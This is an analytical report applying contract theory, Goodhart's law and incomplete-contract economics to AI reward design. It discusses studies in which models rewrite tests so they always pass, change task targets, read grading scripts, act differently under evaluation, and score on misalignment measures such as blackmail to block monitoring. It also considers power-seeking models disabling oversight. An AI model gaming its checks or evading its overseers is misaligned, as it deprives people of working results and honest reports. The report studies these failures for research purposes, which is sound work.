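The gap doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group models that want approval for its own sake with models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model might also have a more innocent reason. Because the grader decided which answers counted as correct throughout training, the model might have learned to treat the grader's standard as the definition of the task, and follow it without caring whether anyone records a score.

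The results also don't meet Turner's criteria. Code with single quotes completes the task as well as code with double quotes, so the style tests never make the model choose between reward and the task. The promise test comes closer, because when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and gave up the tool it needed to finish. But an honest model would have done that too, and keeping a promise doesn't interfere with the reward signal. Some o3 checkpoints looked for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests. Reading the script helps a model score well but doesn't change the reward function.

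An economist who claims only that policies behave as if they pursued reward might not mind which explanation is right. A designer has more reason to care, because the explanations imply different behavior when no grader is present. A model that has adopted the grader's standard as its idea of good work should keep to it, while a model that pursues the score has no reason to. A variant of the experiment, proposed here, could help separate the two. Both copies of the model would read that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, but one would also read that developers discard the grader's scores. If that copy went back to loops, it would have been using comprehensions for the score, though the test wouldn't show whether it pursued the score for its own sake.

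## Does a contract model need an agent that pursues reward?

Whether a contract model needs an agent that pursues reward depends on what the model is for. People who argue about whether policies pursue reward often confuse three claims: that the deployed policy wants reward, that training selects policies that score well, and that the deployed policy responds to incentives stated to it, for instance in a prompt. The CoastRunners boat scored well because OpenAI's training selected for points. But it couldn't have read a message offering a bonus for finishing the race, and its circling doesn't show that it wanted anything.

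Different uses of contract theory rely on different claims:

| Use of contract theory | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Predicting how two policies will differ if a designer trains each on a different reward | Training selects policies that score well |
| Predicting how a deployed policy will react when its prompt states a new payment rule | The policy responds to stated incentives |
| Predicting that a deployed policy will go after reward in situations unlike its training, or tamper with the scoring | The policy wants reward |

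The covariance rule predicts what will happen to an unrewarded quality based on how that quality already varies with the reward. The rule requires only selection by reward, so a designer can use it to choose between two rewards without assuming that the policy wants anything.

### The as-if defence

Mid-twentieth-century economists met a similar objection when critics pointed out that managers don't calculate marginal costs and revenues as the theory of the firm assumes. Milton Friedman replied in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. In Friedman's example, an expert billiards player shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion, so a theory that assumes he has will predict his shots well.

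Armen Alchian had already explained in 1950 why firms might look like profit maximisers without trying to be. Firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be. If the stations move to another road, she can predict the new pattern too, although no traveller has changed route.

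Two training runs can be compared in the same way: when the designer changes the reward, different answers survive. The case for training is in one respect stronger than Alchian's case for firms, because idealised training produces exactly the policy that an agent would choose if it weighed reward against a KL penalty, though the policy itself need not do any such weighing.

But selection can only work on behaviour that is already there. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also pass by editing the problem or the tests. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating, and repeated the training with the same reward. In the final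 evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B now cheated in 96 percent of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

Even the models that cheated successfully did so in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the tests so that they always passed, while Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had cheated without any fine-tuning, changed the target to a number it could reach. Both methods earn full reward. A designer who compares two rewards should therefore start both runs from the same policy, and she can't use a contract model to predict which loophole that policy will find.

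### A test for hidden objectives

Wang and Huang cite Friedman to defend the formula behind their distortion index. They claim only that the policy behaves as if it were maximising some objective of that form. They propose checking this with the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to test whether a person's purchases are consistent with any stable set of preferences. The tester would vary how many tokens the policy can use and how many each quality requires, then look for contradictions in its choices.

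Suppose a unit of accuracy costs 1 token and a unit of clarity costs 2, and a policy with 12 tokens buys 2 units of accuracy and 5 of clarity. With the two prices swapped, it buys 5 units of accuracy and 2 of clarity. Each time, the combination it passed over would have cost only 9 tokens. If more of each quality is better, no single objective can explain both choices. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

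Passing this test would prove little about reward. A policy that always spent half its tokens on each quality would pass, whatever reward its designer had used. The test can show that some objective fits the behaviour, but a researcher has to change the reward and retrain the policy to find out whether the reward has any part in that objective. It is also unclear how anyone would set the number of tokens needed per unit of accuracy.

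Wang and Huang's way of estimating λ, the weight of the evaluation in the policy's behaviour, causes more trouble. They would compare the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. The CoastRunners boat presumably circles the lagoon in both cases, so its λ would be 0, and the formula would then predict that it races perfectly. The estimate makes sense only for a policy that can tell when it is being evaluated and acts differently as a result. That is a kind of response to incentives, which the as-if defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

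The problem comes from Wang and Huang's axiom that the policy's behaviour responds to the evaluation. They say that anyone who denies this must think alignment training is useless. They are right about what happens from one training run to the next, but the boat's finished policy doesn't respond to anything about its evaluation, even though its training worked in the sense that it raised the score. Comparing the policy before and after training would better measure how much the reward shaped it.

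### When the reward changes

Unlike a worker with a new contract, a frozen policy doesn't respond when a developer edits its reward function. Further training does change the policy, but slowly. Suppose it chooses between two coding styles, and each training step multiplies the odds of the rewarded style by exp(0.1). Starting from even odds, it takes about 69 steps to favour that style by 1,000 to 1. If the developer then reverses the reward, returning to even odds takes another 69 steps (this report's calculation). The multitask model has no such lag, because the teacher's effort depends only on his current contract. With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, training would eventually remove the effect of the old reward. A contract model is therefore best justified when the designer starts each run from the same reference policy and trains for long enough.

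### Selection stops where training stops

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

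An agent that wanted reward and knew where it came from would have gone for the coin. So would the agent in a contract model, whether it actually pursues reward or only behaves as if it does. But in training, running right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward, so selection for reward could not favour one over the other. Alchian's economist would have the same problem predicting which way the surviving travellers will turn at a junction that none of them has reached before. Friedman's defence does not help here either, because the model's prediction is wrong.

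Success rates can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way picked up the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues note that even a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In other games in the 2021 study, agents went wrong in different ways. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, though nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all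 the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it needed only half of them.

### The same reward with a different prompt

The agents in these games met situations that training had not covered. Two training runs with the same reward and tasks can also produce policies that behave differently afterwards. One example is inoculation prompting, Anthropic's remedy of telling models during training that hacking was acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models in that November 2025 study of production training still hacked but did not go on to the wider misconduct.

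Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that in practice a model could pass only by cheating. The prompt gave hints about how to cheat, and in some runs it also included the inoculating sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models learned to cheat either way. Jose and Stastny then scored them on ten measures of misalignment, including whether they would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Models that had cheated with the inoculating sentence scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, while those that had cheated without it scored higher. However, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

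The training formula makes clear how this can happen. With the prompt x written out, the update for an answer y is

η · R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

A successful cheat gets the same R with or without the extra sentence. But the sentence changes the direction of the weight update, because making a model more likely to cheat when it has permission is a different change from making it more likely to cheat without permission. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains inoculation similarly, saying that the modified prompt ties the bad behaviour to a context the model won't meet in normal use.

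A toy calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose obedience to the prompt drives 90 percent of a model's attempts and disregard for its developers' wishes drives 10 percent. Without permission, obedience leads to cheating 2 percent of the time and disregard 50 percent. If only cheating passes the tests, 74 percent of the rewarded attempts come from disregard, so training mostly strengthens disregard. If the prompt permits cheating and both tendencies now lead to it half the time, disregard accounts for only 10 percent of the rewarded attempts. (The figures are invented, and real models needn't divide so neatly.)

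A theory whose only input is the reward has to make the same prediction for both runs. An economist could add the prompt to the contract model as one of the contract's circumstances. She would still need to know what an AI becomes more inclined to do in other situations when training rewards it for cheating that the prompt permits, and she can't infer that from the reward.

She cannot get it by asking the model either. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after the same reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained on no such documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing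 association between hacking and misalignment. When other documents linked hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model had not made before, learning to hack made its ethical answers more consequentialist.

### Selection without a single goal

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research have proposed a behavioural selection model that keeps the idea of selection but doesn't assume that the policy has one goal. It concerns cognitive patterns, which are parts of a model's computation that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence over the deployed model if the actions it produces in training cause training to keep it. To predict what a deployed model will do, one asks which patterns would do best under that selection and how likely training is to come across each one.

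Agents with quite different motivations can score equally well in training. One might aim at reward itself. Another might aim at long-term power and score well in order to be deployed. A third might have a set of narrower habits, such as flattering users and writing expected test results into code. If only one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three will behave that way, so nobody could distinguish them by their behaviour in training alone.

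In deployment, these models can behave differently. A model that pursues reward may look for ways to get it that were never available in training. A model that seeks power may try to disable its overseers' controls. A model with the bundle of habits will probably go on flattering people and special-casing tests, but has no reason to attempt anything so ambitious. A contract model replaces all these possibilities with one agent that maximises a single payoff. This simplification is harmless when a designer compares behaviour during training, but it becomes risky if she extrapolates from that behaviour to deployment.

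Because the behavioural selection model is so general, it predicts little without an estimate of how likely each pattern was to begin with. In CoinRun, running right and seeking the coin are equally fit, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the real goal. The behavioural selection model also leaves out anything an AI system might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which could matter more than selection.

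### Contracts that a model can read

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can read the terms it is offered. In the grader-gap experiments, a late checkpoint of o3 changed its behaviour after reading about what its grader rewarded. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how models respond to explicit payoffs in a game based on Holmström's work on teams. An agent can either answer its own question or pay to uncover a danger facing its partner, which it can then warn.

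In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script. The agent earns 0.35 by answering its own question and α − k by helping, where α is its share of a team payoff of 1 and k is the cost of finding the danger. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should help when α exceeds 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, it should help at a share of 0.50 but not at 0.40, even though its help would benefit the team at either share.

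GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as predicted. Across nine values of k, the share at which it began to help in more than half of cases differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average. It never helped at shares just below the threshold and always helped at shares just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra was also close, with an average error of 0.024.

Claude Opus 4.8 had an average error of only 0.030, but it also helped in 46 percent of the cases where this cost it money, so the small error makes the theory look better than it should. Fable 5 helped in 98 percent of such cases. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their stated reasoning they sometimes accepted the loss to protect the partner. Fable 5 was not consistently generous, however. In the full game, where other models replaced the script, it chose to find the danger in 56 percent of cases when this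 was free and in only 6 percent when it cost 0.15. A designer would therefore have to measure how a given model responds to stated incentives in the setting where she plans to use them.

Promising a model a reward seems to have less effect when the model can choose only how hard to try. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent can act on it. But more resources would also help an agent that was indifferent to incentives, just as better tools help a worker on a fixed salary. The result is good evidence that resources matter, but an experiment of this size could have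 missed a small effect from describing incentives.

An agent can also come to fit a contract without reading it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend, pays for the tokens, and receives a share of the result's value. If τ is the smallest share at which a given model is worth running, the principal's best offer is √τ. If τ is 0.04, she should offer 20 percent and would keep 64 percent of the maximum value the model could produce. If she offered 40 percent, she would keep only 54 percent (figures calculated here from the paper's formula).

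Sreenivas and Larson simulated both parties with bandit algorithms, which try different options and come to favour those that have earned the most reward. They based the quality curves on real models' results on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The two sides settled close to the contract and response that contract theory predicts, even though the agent found its response by trial and error, much as Alchian would have expected. However, this agent keeps learning, so it can adjust to a new contract, which a frozen policy can't do.

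Malenfant's game also contains a version of the CoinRun problem. An optimiser rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to raise its score, and team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, but the models had almost stopped looking for the danger. In the games used for optimisation, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions just told the models to avoid whichever option had that value. Success fell to 12.5 percent when the link between danger and visible value was removed, and to zero when it was reversed. With the original instructions, success was 89 percent when the link was removed and 100 percent when it was reversed.

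### What the objection costs each theory

Goodhart's law depends less than contract theory does on policies pursuing reward. Three of its four mechanisms need only a process that favours high scores, and a designer can fit Gao and colleagues' curves without assuming anything about the policy's goals. Only the adversarial mechanism involves a party with its own goals.

Contract theory loses more from this objection because economists built much of it around people who compare the terms on offer. Without evidence that a policy responds to stated incentives, a designer can't assume that it will adjust to a new contract before further training. She can still use the multitask results to compare training runs if she takes the trade-offs from the policy's own answers rather than from a worker's dislike of effort. The results that looked most useful for reward design therefore still apply, but only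 to behaviour that training covered.

Goodhart's law has the same limit. CoinRun rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted, so the reward was not a flawed proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and counts it among cases where a correct reward was not enough. Nobody chose running right as a measure, though it could be called a proxy that stopped tracking its target. Even if we call it that, the law gives no way to work out which proxy an agent will pick up. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to establish that their agent had learned to run right rather than head for the wall at the end of the level.

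The remedy in this case changed the training levels and kept the reward the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

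## What does contract theory say about the gaps that no reward can fill?

Moving the coin around in training helped the CoinRun agents because the researchers knew what would vary later. A designer can't prepare a policy this way for events she hasn't imagined. Unlike Goodhart's law, one branch of contract theory deals with who should decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover an event, and by what standard.

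### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) uses this example to explain what ownership is. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more, because the owner holds the residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide everything about an asset that the contract hasn't given away.

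The two sides will probably agree on a second run whoever owns the press, since both can gain from it. Ownership matters earlier, when they decide what to invest. Suppose the second run would bring in 100 more than it costs to print, but only if the publisher first spends 60 on publicity that no contract can specify (the figures are invented). If the printer owns the press, he can refuse to print, so they bargain and split the 100 equally. The publisher expects only 50, so she doesn't spend the 60. If she owned the press, she would keep the whole 100 and would spend it. But the printer would then have less reason to make improvements. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose investments outside the contract matter more.

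Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, add that it can be best to give control to someone who invests nothing. In their example, a chef and a skipper can each spend 100 on learning a skill that adds 240 to what a tycoon gains from his yacht trips. If the tycoon owns the yacht, each of them bargains only with him, expects half of the 240, or 120, and learns the skill. If the chef owns it, the skipper has to bargain with both of the others and expects only a third, or 80. That is less than the skill costs, so he doesn't learn it. The argument depends on workers who hold back because they expect others to take the proceeds. A policy in training doesn't hold back for that reason, so the argument doesn't show that people should keep control of AI systems that do all the work.

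### Selling the firm to a model

Selling the firm to the agent is the solution when he is indifferent to risk, and it may also be best when his decisions that the contract doesn't cover matter most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the sale as a way of setting the agent's reward. For AI, they suggest basing a system's reward on the wider results its task contributes to. A system that tags photographs on a social network could also earn reward for the network's size, its ad revenue and its success in hiring, and lose reward for bad publicity. They point out that when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the company probably suffered on all of these measures.

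A broad reward would catch some harms that a reward for accurate tags misses, but it is still a proxy. Ad revenue doesn't fall when a tag hurts someone who never complains, and a system could also improve its publicity by making bad tags harder to find. Baker's model of distortion shows how much this could matter. Suppose the system can put effort into accuracy, avoiding offensive tags and concealing bad ones, and all three are equally difficult. The first two are worth 1 per unit and concealment is worth nothing. With each reward set at its best strength, one for accuracy alone captures 50 percent of the possible value, and one that rewards all three equally captures 67 percent. But if each unit of concealment does 1 unit of harm, the broad reward captures only 17 percent, while the narrow one still captures 50 percent (this report's calculation).

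The translation also leaves out control, the original theory's main subject. Grossman and Hart keep ownership separate from pay. Hart and Moore explain that a firm can buy a share of another firm's verifiable profits by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants control. A tagging system rewarded for ad revenue has a share of the profits, but it still chooses only the tags. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal is therefore advice about what to measure, like the multitask results.

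But the question of control does arise for AI. Suppose a coding agent can finish a job only by deleting files that nobody mentioned. It could delete them, ask the user or stop. Training will have made one of these the most likely, whether or not the designer thought about it.

### Approval without control

Requiring a person's approval doesn't necessarily put that person in control. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects are good. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the agent succeeds, she approves his proposal, because choosing for herself without knowing which projects are good could leave her with a much worse one. The agent then has real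 authority even though the principal keeps the formal right to decide.

Let E be the probability that she becomes informed and e the probability that he does. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she expects to gain

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB,

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from his.

The agent benefits from his research only when the principal is uninformed, so he does less of it if he expects her to know more. Suppose B is 1, α is 0.8, and he succeeds 90 percent of the time if she is never informed. Suppose also that his success rate falls in proportion to 1 − E, the chance that she is uninformed. She then gains 0.72 on average if she is never informed, but only 0.68 if she is informed half the time (a calculation added here). She may therefore do better by staying uninformed, because this assures him that she won't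 interfere.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that an AI system's behaviour could depend on how often its overseer intervenes and on what it believes she knows. A policy in training may not need encouragement to do research, but training could produce a similar effect. If the overseer replaces the policy's proposal whenever she knows better, and the reward depends on the final decision, the policy's research affects its reward only when she keeps its proposal. She could avoid this by scoring the proposal itself, so she would have no reason to stay ignorant.

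The danger of approving things unchecked carries over to AI more directly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with too many activities to supervise loses control and approves many poor projects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) asks how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if the managers still sign off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence, request further checks and overrule the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores have not reliably helped people and AI perform better together.

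In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes sense for the principal to approve a proposal unchecked only because the agent's favourite project is, on average, good for her. An overseer who can't assume this about an AI system's proposals should reject those she can't check. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that formal authority always stays at the top of an organisation, because the boss can overturn any decision. That power helps an AI developer only if she would notice which decisions needed overturning.

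When an AI system can make a decision, people may lose the incentive to research it. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of relying on AI to falling asleep at the wheel. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model a principal who lets either a human agent or an AI system decide. The AI system's choices are better aligned with her goals, but she may need the human to learn about the options. If so, she is more likely to let the human decide, to invest less in the AI system's reliability, and to adopt a system that may be biased.

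Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent whose goals differ sharply from the principal's may tell her less when she has the final say. If AI systems had goals of their own, overseers might therefore learn least about the systems that most needed oversight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that overseers might still be able to judge how well aligned a system is by its willingness to ask for human input, because a badly aligned system loses more when a person replaces its choice with her own. They add that counting its requests wouldn't be enough, because the system could ask only about matters where it had little to lose.

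### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and a vase later appears in its path. Its reward counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this example from earlier work on AI safety and ask what a human worker would do if her contract paid her per box and didn't mention vases. She would walk around the vase, because her contract also has implied terms from law and custom. Her employer could charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel guilty.

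A designer could add a general penalty for disturbing things, but whether breaking the vase is wrong depends on the circumstances. Nobody will mind if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building a community's norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want the robot to predict how the community would judge an action and count any disapproval against it. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need "normative resources external to the reward structure" of the particular task.

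Sanctions and her reputation back the implied term for the worker. A robot has no wages or career to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties seem difficult to transfer to AI. They rely instead on the fact that people internalise social penalties as guilt and shame. The robot's counterpart would be a loss assigned to any action that it predicts people would judge wrongful.

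This brings back the proxy problem, because the designer has to train a model to predict those judgements, and the policy may find actions for which the predictions are wrong. The model also has to predict what people would think if they knew what the robot had done. If it predicts only actual punishment, the robot can avoid the penalty by breaking the vase when nobody is watching.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and custom, so they may already be able to make such predictions, but they don't always act on them. In the promise experiment described earlier, a late checkpoint of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure, but still broke its promise.

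The conjecture sets a research agenda but doesn't provide comparative statics. If the robot loses two boxes' worth of reward by walking around the vase, it will walk around it when the predicted penalty is larger than that loss, but contract theory doesn't give the designer a way to calculate the penalty. The idea of implied terms also isn't mainly an economic one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit legal scholars and other social scientists with persuading economists to take it seriously.

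### Norms, laws and constitutions

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, extend this agenda to language models in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They draw explicitly on contract theory, defining a contract as an action by the model together with the reward for it. In their account, the model implicitly accepts or rejects the contract, and rejection means it fails to converge on the desired output. This stretches the idea of a contract, because a model that fails to learn hasn't turned down an offer.

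Their practical suggestions come mostly from other fields. One suggestion, from the study of social norms, is to teach models local customs that have little to do with the main task. A model without this knowledge might recommend a bar in a place where alcohol is prohibited. Norms also change, so a model trained mainly on text from before the pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional. They also borrow methods from welfare economics for combining the preferences of different groups.

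The legal suggestions include standard documentation for models. They also include debate, in which models argue for different answers and a human judge chooses the best-supported one. Stańczak and colleagues compare debate to adversarial legal reasoning, but it also has a counterpart in contract theory. *Behavioural feasible set* recounts Dewatripont and Tirole's finding that advocates supply selective information but that competition between them limits the harm this does.

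Stańczak and colleagues also discuss constitutional AI, in which a developer writes general principles and trains a model to criticise and rewrite its answers to follow them. They note that Anthropic adapted some of Claude's principles from the UN's declaration of human rights and has also experimented with public input. They classify the method as "internal contractual alignment", but it only resembles contracting, since it doesn't use any result from contract theory. Written principles can fill gaps between specific examples, much as the terms implied by courts fill gaps in a contract. However, the developer chooses the principles, whereas neither the employer nor the worker controls the courts. The model also learns the principles from training comparisons, which can be wrong.

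*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on principal-agent theory but proposes a different remedy from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's. People learn the reasons behind a task through socialisation and conversation. An AI agent's principal would have to state them in advance, in a form the agent can follow and the principal can inspect later. A stated reason, such as not damaging other people's property, covers more cases than a ban on breaking vases, but someone still has to interpret it when the boxes are needed urgently.

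Stańczak and colleagues also present an objection to their own framework. The objection is that treating alignment as an incomplete contract makes the gaps look like missing information that the designer should supply, when people disagree about what AI systems should do in schools, hospitals and courts, and their values change. On this view, deciding whose standards fill the gaps is a political question, and unspecified objectives give the people affected a chance to help decide. The objection applies equally to discussions of Goodhart's law that take the true objective as given.

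### Do unforeseen events make contracts incomplete?

Economists have disputed the foundations of this theory since the 1990s. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can't describe future events may still be able to estimate how likely they are to gain or lose various amounts. They can write the contract in terms of those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later. Their "irrelevance theorem" is that, under certain conditions, the parties do no worse for being unable to describe events in advance.

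For this to work, the parties must report their gains and losses truthfully. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) explains how a contract could ensure this. In an invented example, a buyer values a good at 10 but claims to value it at 6. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays a fine and must choose between buying at 8 and not buying. Someone who valued the good at 6 would refuse, but this buyer does better by buying, which exposes the lie. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays twice the fine for a false challenge. With a similar check on the seller's claims about cost, both sides do best by telling the truth.

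The seller's fine is the weak point. It must go to a third party, because otherwise the buyer would have a reason to make valid challenges fail. But just before the fine is paid, the buyer and seller would both rather split the money. Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998), and Segal, in *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999), answered the criticism with models in which the parties can't commit themselves not to renegotiate. In Segal's model, only one of many possible trades is worthwhile. As the number of possible trades grows, the outcome under any long-term contract approaches the one that incomplete-contract theorists had assumed.

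Maskin replies that the fine could be a gamble in which the seller is equally likely to win a large sum from the buyer or lose the same sum to them. A risk-averse seller would dread this, while a risk-neutral buyer would gain nothing from it on average. This works only if at least one party is risk-averse, so it would not help if both were risk-neutral, as a policy in training is.

Oliver Hart later offered a different explanation of why contracts are incomplete. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) presents it alongside the critics' complaint that the theory lacked one. A contract sets expectations, and a seller who feels unfairly treated may deliver worse goods, so a simple fixed price can be better than detailed terms. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku outlines this theory and adds that nobody observes Maskin and Tirole's mechanisms in practice. But resentment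 probably doesn't explain the gaps in an AI system's reward. Maskin suggests that the limits of human foresight might explain incompleteness better, though in 2002 he knew of no useful model of them.

This dispute affects Aghion and Tirole's results less. Maskin and Tirole list the Aghion-Tirole model among the few in which an authority relationship is the best complete contract. Tirole (1999) likewise argues in *Incomplete Contracts* that complete-contract methods may be able to explain both authority and ownership.

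The irrelevance theorem is also of limited use in reward design. Maskin and Tirole note that the standard principal-agent model, in which only the agent makes an effort, violates one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also removes only the difficulty of describing events, not the difficulty of verifying them. Human feedback avoids some of the need for description, because raters can recognise a good answer without specifying it in advance. But raters can't reward a model for avoiding a security flaw they don't notice, and no rater may be available when a robot encounters the vase after deployment.
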